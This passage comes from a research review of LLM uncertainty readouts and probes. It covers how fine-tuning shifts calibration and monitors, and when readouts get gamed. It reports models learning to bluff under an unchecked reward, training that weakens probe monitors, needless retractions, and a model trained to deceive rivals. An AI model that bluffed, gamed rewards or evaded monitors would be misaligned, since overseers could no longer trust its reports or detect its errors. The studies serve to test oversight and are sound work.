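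For RLVR, the change can be much smaller. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on HotpotQA with an ordinary correctness reward and computed confidence from semantic entropy over sampled answers. The table shows averages across four question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after RLVR | AUROC before | AUROC after RLVR |
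|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

Some individual results shifted more than these averages. Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.705 to 0.809, and its ECE on NQ-Open, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 0.119 to 0.169. Still, the averages don't support the same work's claim that a correctness reward degrades calibration in general. At least the Llama model seems to have been instruction-tuned already, so an earlier training stage may have degraded its calibration.

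Yu and colleagues also tried an extra reward for right answers that agree with the other samples and wrong answers that disagree with them. It lowered average ECE to between 0.108 and 0.130 and raised AUROC to between 0.805 and 0.868. A developer who plans to use agreement as the readout can therefore train for it without adding a token or having the model state a number.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the ranking of outputs

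If SFT tends to preserve calibration, it might also preserve ranking. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested this with six models, from the small BART Base to Qwen2.5-14B. It fine-tuned each model on English–Afrikaans translation, on SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and on GSM8K. Twelve confidence scores, computed from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated outputs, give 216 combinations of task, model and score.

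A translation is better or worse rather than right or wrong, so the metric is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). A program discards outputs in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracks the average quality of the rest. With $A$ for the area under the resulting curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The paper calls this calibration, but PRR measures ranking, unlike ECE.

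After SFT, PRR was worse in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). The paper concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the model before fine-tuning. One reason is that SFT tends to raise token probabilities on most outputs, whether or not they have improved. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on SQuAD, confidence rose while answer quality fell on 51% of the test questions between the first pass through the data and the end of training. Confidence also depends slightly on how closely a question resembles the training examples, and a close resemblance doesn't guarantee a good answer. Scores based on agreement tended to err the other way, with confidence falling on outputs that had improved.

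The 112-to-104 split makes the results look more evenly mixed than they were. Some of the twelve scores rise with confidence and others, such as entropy, fall with it, and the published results don't adjust the signs to match. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR of the average token log-probability rose by 0.626 and that of the average token entropy fell by 0.638. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the tally counts the second as a decline.

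The results are clearer for the average token log-probability on its own. After fine-tuning, its ranking improved for all six models on SQuAD and for five of six on translation, but got worse for four of six on GSM8K. Two of those four declines, for BART and Flan-T5, are doubtful because all twelve of these models' GSM8K scores changed by almost the same amount, between 0.467 and 0.484 up or down. This suggests an artefact of the metric, perhaps because these small models solve so few problems.

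Much of the change may also come from learning the task. Before SFT, some of these models weren't really attempting it, so there were few real attempts for their confidence scores to rank. From the end of the first pass through the data to the end of training, 110 of the 216 combinations got worse, but only two significantly. Later training can still matter in some cases, since PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next, and the score that ranked best could change.

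In a further test on TruthfulQA, the unmodified average token log-probability was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Its AUROC ranged from 0.399 to 0.687 across the models before SFT and from 0.465 to 0.639 afterward. For most of these models, the score separated right from wrong answers poorly even before fine-tuning, so there was little performance to lose.

### Answer tokens after written reasoning

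Reasoning models pose a different problem for token probabilities, because the final answer can have a probability near 1 even when it is wrong. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied tasks in which the final answer is a single token, such as an option letter or "Safe". They started from the released, already post-trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and sampled 64 responses to each question. Depending on the model and dataset, the final token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.85% of responses, whether the answer was right or wrong.

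To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token only copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer. Any doubt would show up as different conclusions in different samples.

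Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that RLVR can't restore calibration here, because it reinforces sampled responses and almost none of them has a moderate token probability. Plain RLVR wouldn't favour such responses anyway, since it gives a correct answer the same reward whatever its probability. The shortage matters more to a developer who adds a calibration reward for whole responses, because that reward would have almost no such responses to reinforce. Training a model to state its confidence runs into the same problem when it rarely samples some confidence values.

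Their remedy changes the loss on the answer token and keeps the usual RLVR update for every other token. The new target puts all the probability on the answer if it's right and spreads it evenly over the options if it's wrong. They trained on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 from OpenAI's content-moderation set, and tested on unfamiliar data from OpenBookQA and XSTest. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model.

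| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (new) | Moderation | XSTest (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% / 0.168 | 91.6% / 0.072 | 81.8% / 0.173 | 83.6% / 0.155 |
| SFT | 81.3% / 0.060 | 91.8% / 0.043 | 88.1% / 0.039 | 86.8% / 0.068 |
| RLVR | 83.8% / 0.148 | 94.4% / 0.049 | 88.8% / 0.107 | 86.2% / 0.135 |
| RLVR with the new loss | 82.4% / 0.106 | 95.6% / 0.018 | 88.5% / 0.071 | 88.7% / 0.064 |

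RLVR alone lowered ECE for all three models on all four datasets, because accuracy went up while confidence stayed near 1. The new loss lowered ECE by a further 0.03 to 0.08. SFT often produced the lowest ECE, but it trained the models to give the answer token without reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of reasoning.

The new loss also has a built-in bias. With $K$ options and a chance $p$ that the answer is right, the average target for the chosen token is

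$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

which is always above $p$ unless the model is certain. In a task with two options, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets a target of 80%. At the 88.5% accuracy in the moderation column, this bias alone would produce an ECE of about 0.058, most of the measured 0.071. The bias is easy to undo afterwards. With two options, a program can double the reading and subtract 1.

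### Frozen probes on later checkpoints

A frozen probe is one that an engineer fits to one version of a model and applies unchanged to a later version. It can fail in two ways. If fine-tuning adds 2 to the probe's weighted sum for every answer, a reading of 0.50 becomes 0.88, but the answers keep their ranking, and the engineer can correct the readings by subtracting one fitted constant from the sum. If fine-tuning instead mixes right and wrong answers along the probe's direction, the engineer has to refit the probe's weights, which works only if the hidden states still contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

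Most of the evidence concerns probes that flag harmful requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied both unchanged to a later release of the model. In 18 comparisons across 16 updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

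In the worst case, going from the pretrained Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version raised the share of harmless prompts the probe flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. The share of harmful prompts it caught also rose, from 40% to 79%, as expected if all the scores had moved up together. In a second set of tests, on updates to instruction-tuned models, a shift and a stretch of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for most of the change in the share flagged. Estimates based on the shift and stretch were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual share in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, but in only 77.3% of the 22 where the share had changed substantially.

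Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found similar stability in ranking. In the successors of four pretrained models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of unchanged probes differed from its original value by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. A 35° rotation still leaves $\cos 35° \approx 0.82$ of the separation along the old direction, which is usually enough to preserve the ranking. Comparing a probe's direction before and after training is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

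The type of update seems to matter. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone barely changed models' hidden states, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals. In Shire and Kim's tests, the later post-training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 (DPO, then RLVR) changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter.

Fine-tuning harms a probe more when it targets what the probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), training on privacy hurt privacy probes most, and refitting the probes recovered most of the loss. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of 8.1 points after Qwen2.5-7B was trained on just 256 refusal examples, and no comparable drop from storing the weights at lower precision. By analogy, training a model to abstain or state its confidence might be the update most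 likely to degrade an uncertainty probe.

Truth probes are more closely related to uncertainty, and they transferred well in one comparison. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), probes fitted to the pretrained Mistral-7B also worked on the instruction-tuned version, classifying statements as true or false about as accurately as probes fitted to that version. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes refitted after OLMo-3's post-training made fewer errors than those fitted before it.

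The effect of fine-tuning on a probe may also depend on which token the probe reads. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred with little loss when they read the text itself. At the last position, where the model is about to answer, even refitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families. Uncertainty probes often read at or near that position.

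None of these studies tests whether a probe still predicts a model's own errors after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that tests this in models that take both images and text. Post-training mostly shifted the probe's scores by a constant, which preserved their ranking but changed their calibration.

Such a probe is harder to repair than a harm probe. To restore the rate of false alarms, Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts and reset the threshold. They needed no new labels, because a harmless prompt stays harmless when the model changes. A correctness probe does need new labels, because the fine-tuned model gives new answers and somebody has to mark them right or wrong. The concurrent study shows that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every update. For example, two models could produce identical scores, but one could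 be right on 80% of the answers that score 0.7 and the other on 60%.

### A reported drop after RLVR

One result seems to contradict the finding that rankings are stable. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, quotes a finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that the average AUROC of deception probes across four models fell to 0.376 after RLVR, when the probes were tested outside the domain they were fitted on. The ranking had partly reversed even though the training did not optimize against the probes, which might suggest that the models had learned to hide the truth.

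Jayabahu shows that a reversal can arise without any loss of information. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations may track either one. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the answer the model should give gets the true bit backwards.

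In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to deceive every rival, the probe fitted only to ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so this probe may have detected a copy of the prompt retained in the hidden states. The experiment still shows that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

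Refitting a probe can also mislead. Under one wording of the instructions to an untrained Llama model, a refitted probe and a frozen one were both perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on rival conversations the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. A researcher who refits a probe at each checkpoint and reports only those results may mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

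Jayabahu neither reproduces nor disputes the drop after RLVR, so this remains only a possible explanation. All of this concerns deception, but an uncertainty probe could have the same problem if the right answers in its fitting data are also the ones the model gives without hesitation. Training that makes the model write every answer without hesitation would then break the probe, even if the hidden states still separated right answers from wrong ones.

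### Refitting after fine-tuning

A developer who has fine-tuned a model should first collect its new answers to questions from the intended use, grade them, and compute the readout's AUROC. If the readout no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones reliably, the developer needs a new probe or a different readout. If it still does, a temperature or a Platt map can correct the scale, and a few hundred labels may be enough to fit it. Checking the result at each confidence level takes more labels, because in a bin where 80% of answers are right, 100 labels estimate the accuracy only to within about 8 percentage points.

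The table includes earlier results by Kadavath and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues. "None found" marks readouts for which we found no direct before-and-after test.

| Readout | What was measured | What moved | What refitting needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probability, no reasoning | GPT-4 before and after post-training; an RLHF model in Kadavath and colleagues | Scale: GPT-4's ECE went from 0.007 to 0.074 | Labels for one temperature, which largely worked for the RLHF model |
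| Answer-token probability after reasoning | Qwen3 before and after RLVR | Confidence stayed near 1; ECE fell as accuracy rose | A loss on the answer token, or another readout |
| Average token log-probability of longer outputs | Six models before and after SFT | Ranking: better on SQuAD, mostly better on translation, mostly worse on GSM8K | Labels or quality scores for the new task, to choose a score again |
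| Agreement among samples | Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO; three models after RLVR | Calibration: much worse after DPO, little average change after RLVR | Labels for a map, and several samples per question |
| Stated confidence without confidence training | Qwen2.5-7B before and after RLVR, in Damani and colleagues | On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 and AUROC from 0.54 to 0.50 | Confidence training, since no map can repair a ranking at chance |
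| Stated confidence after confidence training | None found for later fine-tuning on other data | Unknown | Labels for a map, or more confidence training |
| Abstention or confidence token | None found for later fine-tuning on other data | Unknown | Labels, and probably more training of the token |
| Auxiliary head | None found | Unknown | Labelled answers from the new model |
| Linear probe for the model's own errors | None found for text-only models; one study of image-and-text models, described by Shire and Kim | Scale drifted, ranking survived | Labelled answers from the new model |
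| Linear probe for harmful requests | 16 model updates in Shire and Kim | AUROC by at most 0.0058; false alarms from 1% to as much as 15% | Stored harmless prompts, with no new labels |

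## Tests under pressure: whether a readout can be gamed

Gaming means that a score improves while the thing it stands for does not. The definition doesn't require intent.

Gaming has at least three sources. A flawed reward can reinforce a report that nobody checks. Developers can train against a readout by using its score as the reward. In a conversation, a user's message can change the score without changing the model's weights. To detect gaming in any of these cases, an experimenter needs another measurement of the same property, preferably one that was not used in training.

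### A reward for a verdict that nobody checks

Suppose a model reviews programs. If it answers "buggy", it must give a failing input that a checker can run. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm the verdict, because a program that passes a test may still have a bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when a reward for this unchecked verdict teaches a model to bluff, that is, to call a buggy program correct.

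Let the unchecked verdict earn $b$ and a bug report with a valid input earn $r$, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's input is valid. On a buggy program, a bluff always earns $b$ and a bug report earns $pr$ on average. In a GRPO group of $n$ answers with $k$ bluffs, the expected advantages over the group's average are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{report}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

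Every mixed group therefore favours the bluff if $pr/b$ is below 1 and the bug report if it is above 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, on school mathematics, and on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A checker could have verified both verdicts on the puzzles, but they deliberately left one unchecked. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they define as ending with 20% honest verdicts or fewer. In six of the seven set-ups, runs with a low enough ratio did collapse, to 3% honest verdicts or fewer. In the mathematics runs the unchecked answer was "I don't know", so the models that collapsed abstained needlessly.

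When the ratio is just below 1, honest verdicts can either collapse or recover, because training on checked reports also makes the model better at writing them. On the easier puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honest verdicts fell sharply and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. The control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so writing better reports did not increase the reward. Honest verdicts collapsed in all nine control runs with a ratio below 1.

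Rewarding bug reports much more heavily causes the opposite error. At a reward ratio of 3, the two code models labeled correct programs as correct only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74%.

In the puzzle experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a readout that the reward never used. Before the reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to detect whether a statement follows from a puzzle. They applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models and found AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. At its original cutoff, however, the probe classified 55–98% of the statements that don't follow as following, the same mistake the models made in their answers. A probe that read only the model's verdict would have performed close to chance, because the collapsed models gave nearly the same verdict on every statement. In the deception game that Jayabahu studied, by contrast, a probe could go wrong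 by tracking the answer the model was supposed to give. In the puzzle experiment, the probe still ranked the statements well, and an engineer could have reset the cutoff using some newly labelled puzzles.

### Features as Rewards

Training a model on a readout's score is a harder test, because the training can reward the model for exploiting any flaw in the readout. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probe scores to train a model to hallucinate less, meaning to make fewer factual claims that a web search does not support.

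Their motive was partly cost. They estimate that judging the first 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost at least \$344,000, whereas the probes cost about \$3,800.

The labels came from about 77,000 long answers that Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims, checked them by web search and marked 23% as unsupported. For each unsupported claim, Gemma chose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and wrote a short continuation. Gemini then judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

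Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's hidden states. One finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates the chance that a claim is unsupported. The other two estimate the chance that a correction or a retraction succeeds. All four use attention over many tokens, so they are more complex than linear probes.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the first two probes flag suspicious claims, and the model samples 32 responses to each flagged claim. A copy of the original Gemma reads each response, and a reward probe scores the copy's hidden states. The copy also judges whether the text is readable and specific, and text that fails receives no reward or a small penalty.

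The probe reads the hidden states $h_{\theta_0}(y)$ that a frozen copy of the model, with weights $\theta_0$, computes from the text $y$. Training updates the model's own weights $\theta$, but the probe's score doesn't depend on the model's own hidden states $h_\theta(y)$, so the model can't earn reward by rearranging them. Training can raise the score only by changing the text, though the model might still find text that the probe scores too highly.

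Hallucinations fell by 58% with the whole pipeline, which inserts the best of 32 sampled corrections or retractions into the answer as the model writes. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Part of the 58% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
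| After counting repaired claims and subtracting false alarms | 7.4 | 13 points |

Most of the reduction therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. With the same detectors and one inserted response per flagged claim, the untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31%. Training and choosing among 32 samples together added the other 27 percentage points.

A model could hallucinate less simply by making fewer claims. The trained model on its own made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), though the number fell to about 59 with the insertions. In 999 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which suggests that their overall quality hadn't changed much.

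The model also does not appear to have learned to make errors that the detectors miss. They caught 62% of unsupported claims before training and 61% after, even though the second test used the trained model's own hidden states.

The reward probes were under more pressure, because training had optimized their scores directly. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 responses, once from the frozen copy's hidden states and once from the trained model's. Either way, the chosen responses corrected 23% of the genuine errors that the detectors flagged and properly retracted another 32–33%. This shows that the probes ranked responses equally well on the trained model, but not that a score of 0.7 still meant a 70% chance of success.

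One result does fit the definition of gaming. When the detectors flagged a claim that was supported, the original model stood by it 29–43% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. This is probably because standing by a claim earned no reward, and the retraction probe was trained only on unsupported claims, so its training data contained no needless retractions. The damage is limited because there was only about one false alarm per answer and the 58% already accounts for them.

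In about 3% of cases, a bad insertion also derailed the rest of the answer. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected a detail and later wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

An earlier version of the experiment used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's poor grading. The set-ups differed too much for a fair comparison, but the result shows that using a weak readout as a reward can increase hallucination.

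Gemini produced the labels used to train the probes and also graded the final results, so a falsehood that it consistently marks as true could count as a success in both training and evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, it was easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes. They caution that further optimization might change this. Training lasted 360 steps and penalized drift from a reference model, so the experiment provides little evidence about much longer or less constrained training.

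### Two other experiments that trained on probe scores

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, also used a frozen copy, but to reduce what they call reasoning theater, the text a model writes after it could already give the right answer. To label a solution, they cut it off after each step and made the model answer immediately. They counted every step after the first one that yielded the right answer as theater. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the original model's hidden states. During GRPO, a right answer received no reward if the probe's average score for its reasoning was too high.

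On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of solutions that the probe classified as theater fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. The other three benchmarks provide weaker evidence. The number of these solutions fell from 3 in 500 to none on GSM8K and from 8 to 4 on MMLU-Redux. On a set of tool-use tasks, the measure fell from 0.527 to 0.468, but the confidence intervals overlap.

These figures come from the probe that shaped the training, so Parekh and Goyal added several checks on LiveCodeBench:

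- They made fresh labels by cutting off new solutions in the same way. The original probe separated theater from other reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training.
- GPT-4.1, which saw neither probe scores nor labels, rated 73% of the trained model's solutions as free of theater, compared with 49% for a model trained without the filter.
- A new probe, fitted to the trained model, showed a fall from 0.290 to 0.069, close to the original probe's result.
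- Another judge compared pairs of solutions and found the unfiltered model's more padded in only 57% of them.

Together these checks make it unlikely that only the probe score improved. The perfect AUROC is surprising, though, since the same probe had scored 0.928 on held-out text before training. The audit may have contained easier cases.

Lower accuracy could itself reduce the theater count, because a solution that never reaches the right answer can't count as theater under these labels. In the final test on 131 problems, the filtered model solved 18.3% and the unfiltered one 21.4%, a difference of about 4 problems. That is too few to explain why the filtered model had 25 fewer solutions classified as theater. Each condition had only one training run. Parekh and Goyal also warn that a filter with a badly chosen target could remove useful expressions of uncertainty.

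Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using linear probes to train Gemma-3-1B, a small pretrained model. In the first, the original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the replies a probe scored as least and most toxic became the preferred and rejected replies for DPO. In the second, they trained the model with SFT on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty. They then measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of held-out probes, and of new probes fitted after training.

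| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

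The original model gave toxic replies to 22–23% of prompts. DPO reduced this rate, and the probes still worked afterwards. SFT on toxic comments raised the rate, and using a probe as a penalty prevented only a little of the increase. That probe lost some accuracy, while a new probe did slightly better than before. This is what one would expect if the model had partly evaded the first probe while its hidden states still reflected toxicity.

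DPO uses the probe only to rank finished text. In SFT, the gradient of the penalty passes through the probe into the hidden states, so training can lower the score without making the text less toxic. Wehner and Fritz suggest this is why the results differ, but they ran each condition once and tested toxicity on 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by three replies. A text classifier damaged the probes more than the probes' own scores did, a surprising result that needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

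In other work, including some runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training left models with internal monitors that no longer detected what they were built to detect. In that paper's more successful runs, new probes fitted after training still detected harmful replies with AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 and dishonest ones with AUROCs of 0.98–0.99, close to the values before training.

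### When a user pushes back

A conversation can change a readout without any training. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and it answered 59.5% correctly. Tran then tried four follow-up messages on the same answers. In the lighthouse example, a user might reply to "1874" with "That's wrong, it was 1847." Tran built the probe from the first answers and did not change it for the follow-ups.

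| Follow-up message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token-probability score | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees and asks again | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

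The first two messages produce the clearest gaming. They contain no new evidence, and accuracy fell slightly, but the token-probability score and the probe score both rose. On the 81 answers that stayed wrong after the model was asked again, the probe score rose by 0.38 on average, or by 0.32 when Tran used probes that had not been trained on the question. A program that asks twice and accepts any answer whose probe score rises would accept nearly all of these errors. Among the other models tested on new questions, the effect persisted only in Llama-3-8B, where it was 0.20.

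Stated confidence fell after every message, even when the user agreed or supplied the right answer. An overseer therefore can't treat a fall as a sign that the model has detected an error. The pattern also doesn't hold across models, since Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages.

When the user insisted on a wrong answer, 30 right answers became wrong and no wrong answer became right. AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.729 for stated confidence, but fell from 0.852 to 0.630 for the token-probability score and from 0.848 to 0.649 for the probe. P(True) stayed at about 0.86, so it was the only readout that ranked answers well both before and after the user's message.

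The fall in the ECE of stated confidence, from 0.497 to 0.375, is misleading. Average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 while accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44, so the model was still underconfident by about 0.3.

Letting the model abstain didn't separate wrong answers from right ones well either. When Tran invited it to abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong, but also on 62% of those that had stayed right.

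### Which readouts the reward reaches

The more directly a training reward acts on a readout, the more the readout's reliability depends on how the reward is designed. A reward for stated confidence acts directly on the number the model reports, and some such rewards favour deliberate errors or leave the numbers clustered at a few values. A probe that plays no part in training is affected less directly, but its readings can still drift.

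| Readout | How training can move it | Safeguard tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe outside the reward (Bottman and Oblomkov) | Side effects on hidden states | Known correct labels | Ranking survived, cutoff failed |
| Probe on a frozen copy (Prasad and colleagues) | Only through the text | Frozen copy; Gemini's grades of new answers | Ranking survived 360 steps; needless retractions increased |
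| Probe on a frozen copy (Parekh and Goyal) | Only through the text | Frozen copy; fresh labels; a new probe; separate judges | All checks agreed on the direction |
| Probe that ranks finished replies (Wehner and Fritz) | Through the choice of text | Held-out and new probes | AUROC of at least 0.926 |
| Probe as a penalty in the loss (Wehner and Fritz) | Directly through hidden states | Held-out and new probes | The single training probe lost 0.032 of AUROC; a new one lost nothing |

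A frozen copy requires an extra pass through a second model, and it can't help when the probe itself is wrong about a text, as in the needless retractions.

Held-out probes can reveal that a model has adapted to one probe. They are weaker evidence when all the probes are trained on the same kind of data, because they may miss the same things. The probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, but all were trained on labels from the same toxicity classifier. If a new probe works, that shows only that the hidden states still contain the information. The probe already in use may still be unreliable.

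The best check is fresh labels from a source that the training didn't use. They can reveal a shifted cutoff, a lost ranking or an unwanted change in behaviour, but only if the sample includes cases that the reward didn't cover. The evaluation found the needless retractions because it also graded what the model did with supported claims, which had never been given to the reward probes.

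## Deployed systems: what users and overseers can read and use

The readouts an overseer can use depend on their access to the model. Developers usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their programs send it questions. Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text.

| Overseer | Stated confidence, abstentions, agreement among samples | Token-probability scores, P(True), confidence tokens | Auxiliary heads, linear probes |
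|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Yes | No | No |
| Developer using a company's API | Yes | For some models | No |
| Company that runs the model, or anyone running open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A confidence token is part of the vocabulary, but reading it properly requires access to token probabilities. CREDO's hundreds of usable thresholds come from two logits, but a chat user would see at most an "H" or an "L". A company could compute such a score, or a probe's, on its own servers and send it with the answer. Outside developers would then have to trust the score or check it on their own labelled answers.

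### Disappearing token probabilities

Google added token probabilities (logprobs) to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, recommended them for building more reliable applications. Newer Gemini models no longer return them. In a forum post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for them from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and now produced an error. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's forum was that the omission is intentional in Gemini 3.x models. According to J_Kvt, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned token probabilities.

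OpenAI's models return token probabilities only in some modes. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for these probabilities whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model returns token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and the restriction doesn't apply when they do. Probabilities can be missing even without reasoning. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that those two earlier models returned an empty list of probabilities when the answer had to follow a fixed data format, which many programs require.

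Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the field that requests token probabilities among those this interface ignores, usually without an error message. A monitoring program switched to Claude through this interface could keep running without its confidence score. The interface also returns only one answer per request, so measuring agreement among five answers takes five requests.

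This was the case in late 2026, and any new release could change it. Losing access to token probabilities matters less for reasoning models, because Yaldiz and colleagues found that the final answer token has a probability near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. It matters more for quick classification without reasoning, where Kumaran found that token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

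### Abstention in public models

Anyone can see when a model declines to answer, so outsiders can measure abstention even in closed models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. The models answer without web search or documents, and the researchers tell them in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

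A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer 0. If $c$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $i$ the share answered incorrectly, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100\,(c - i), \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{1-c}$$

A hallucination rate of 69% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 69% instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

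The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and omits questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the page in autumn 2026, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

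Based on these figures, Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers is $0.68 - 0.46 = 0.22$, so its hallucination rate is $0.22/0.32$, or about 69%. For Carbon, solving $c - 0.11(1-c) = 0.54$ gives an accuracy of about 59%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum reasoning) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high reasoning) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

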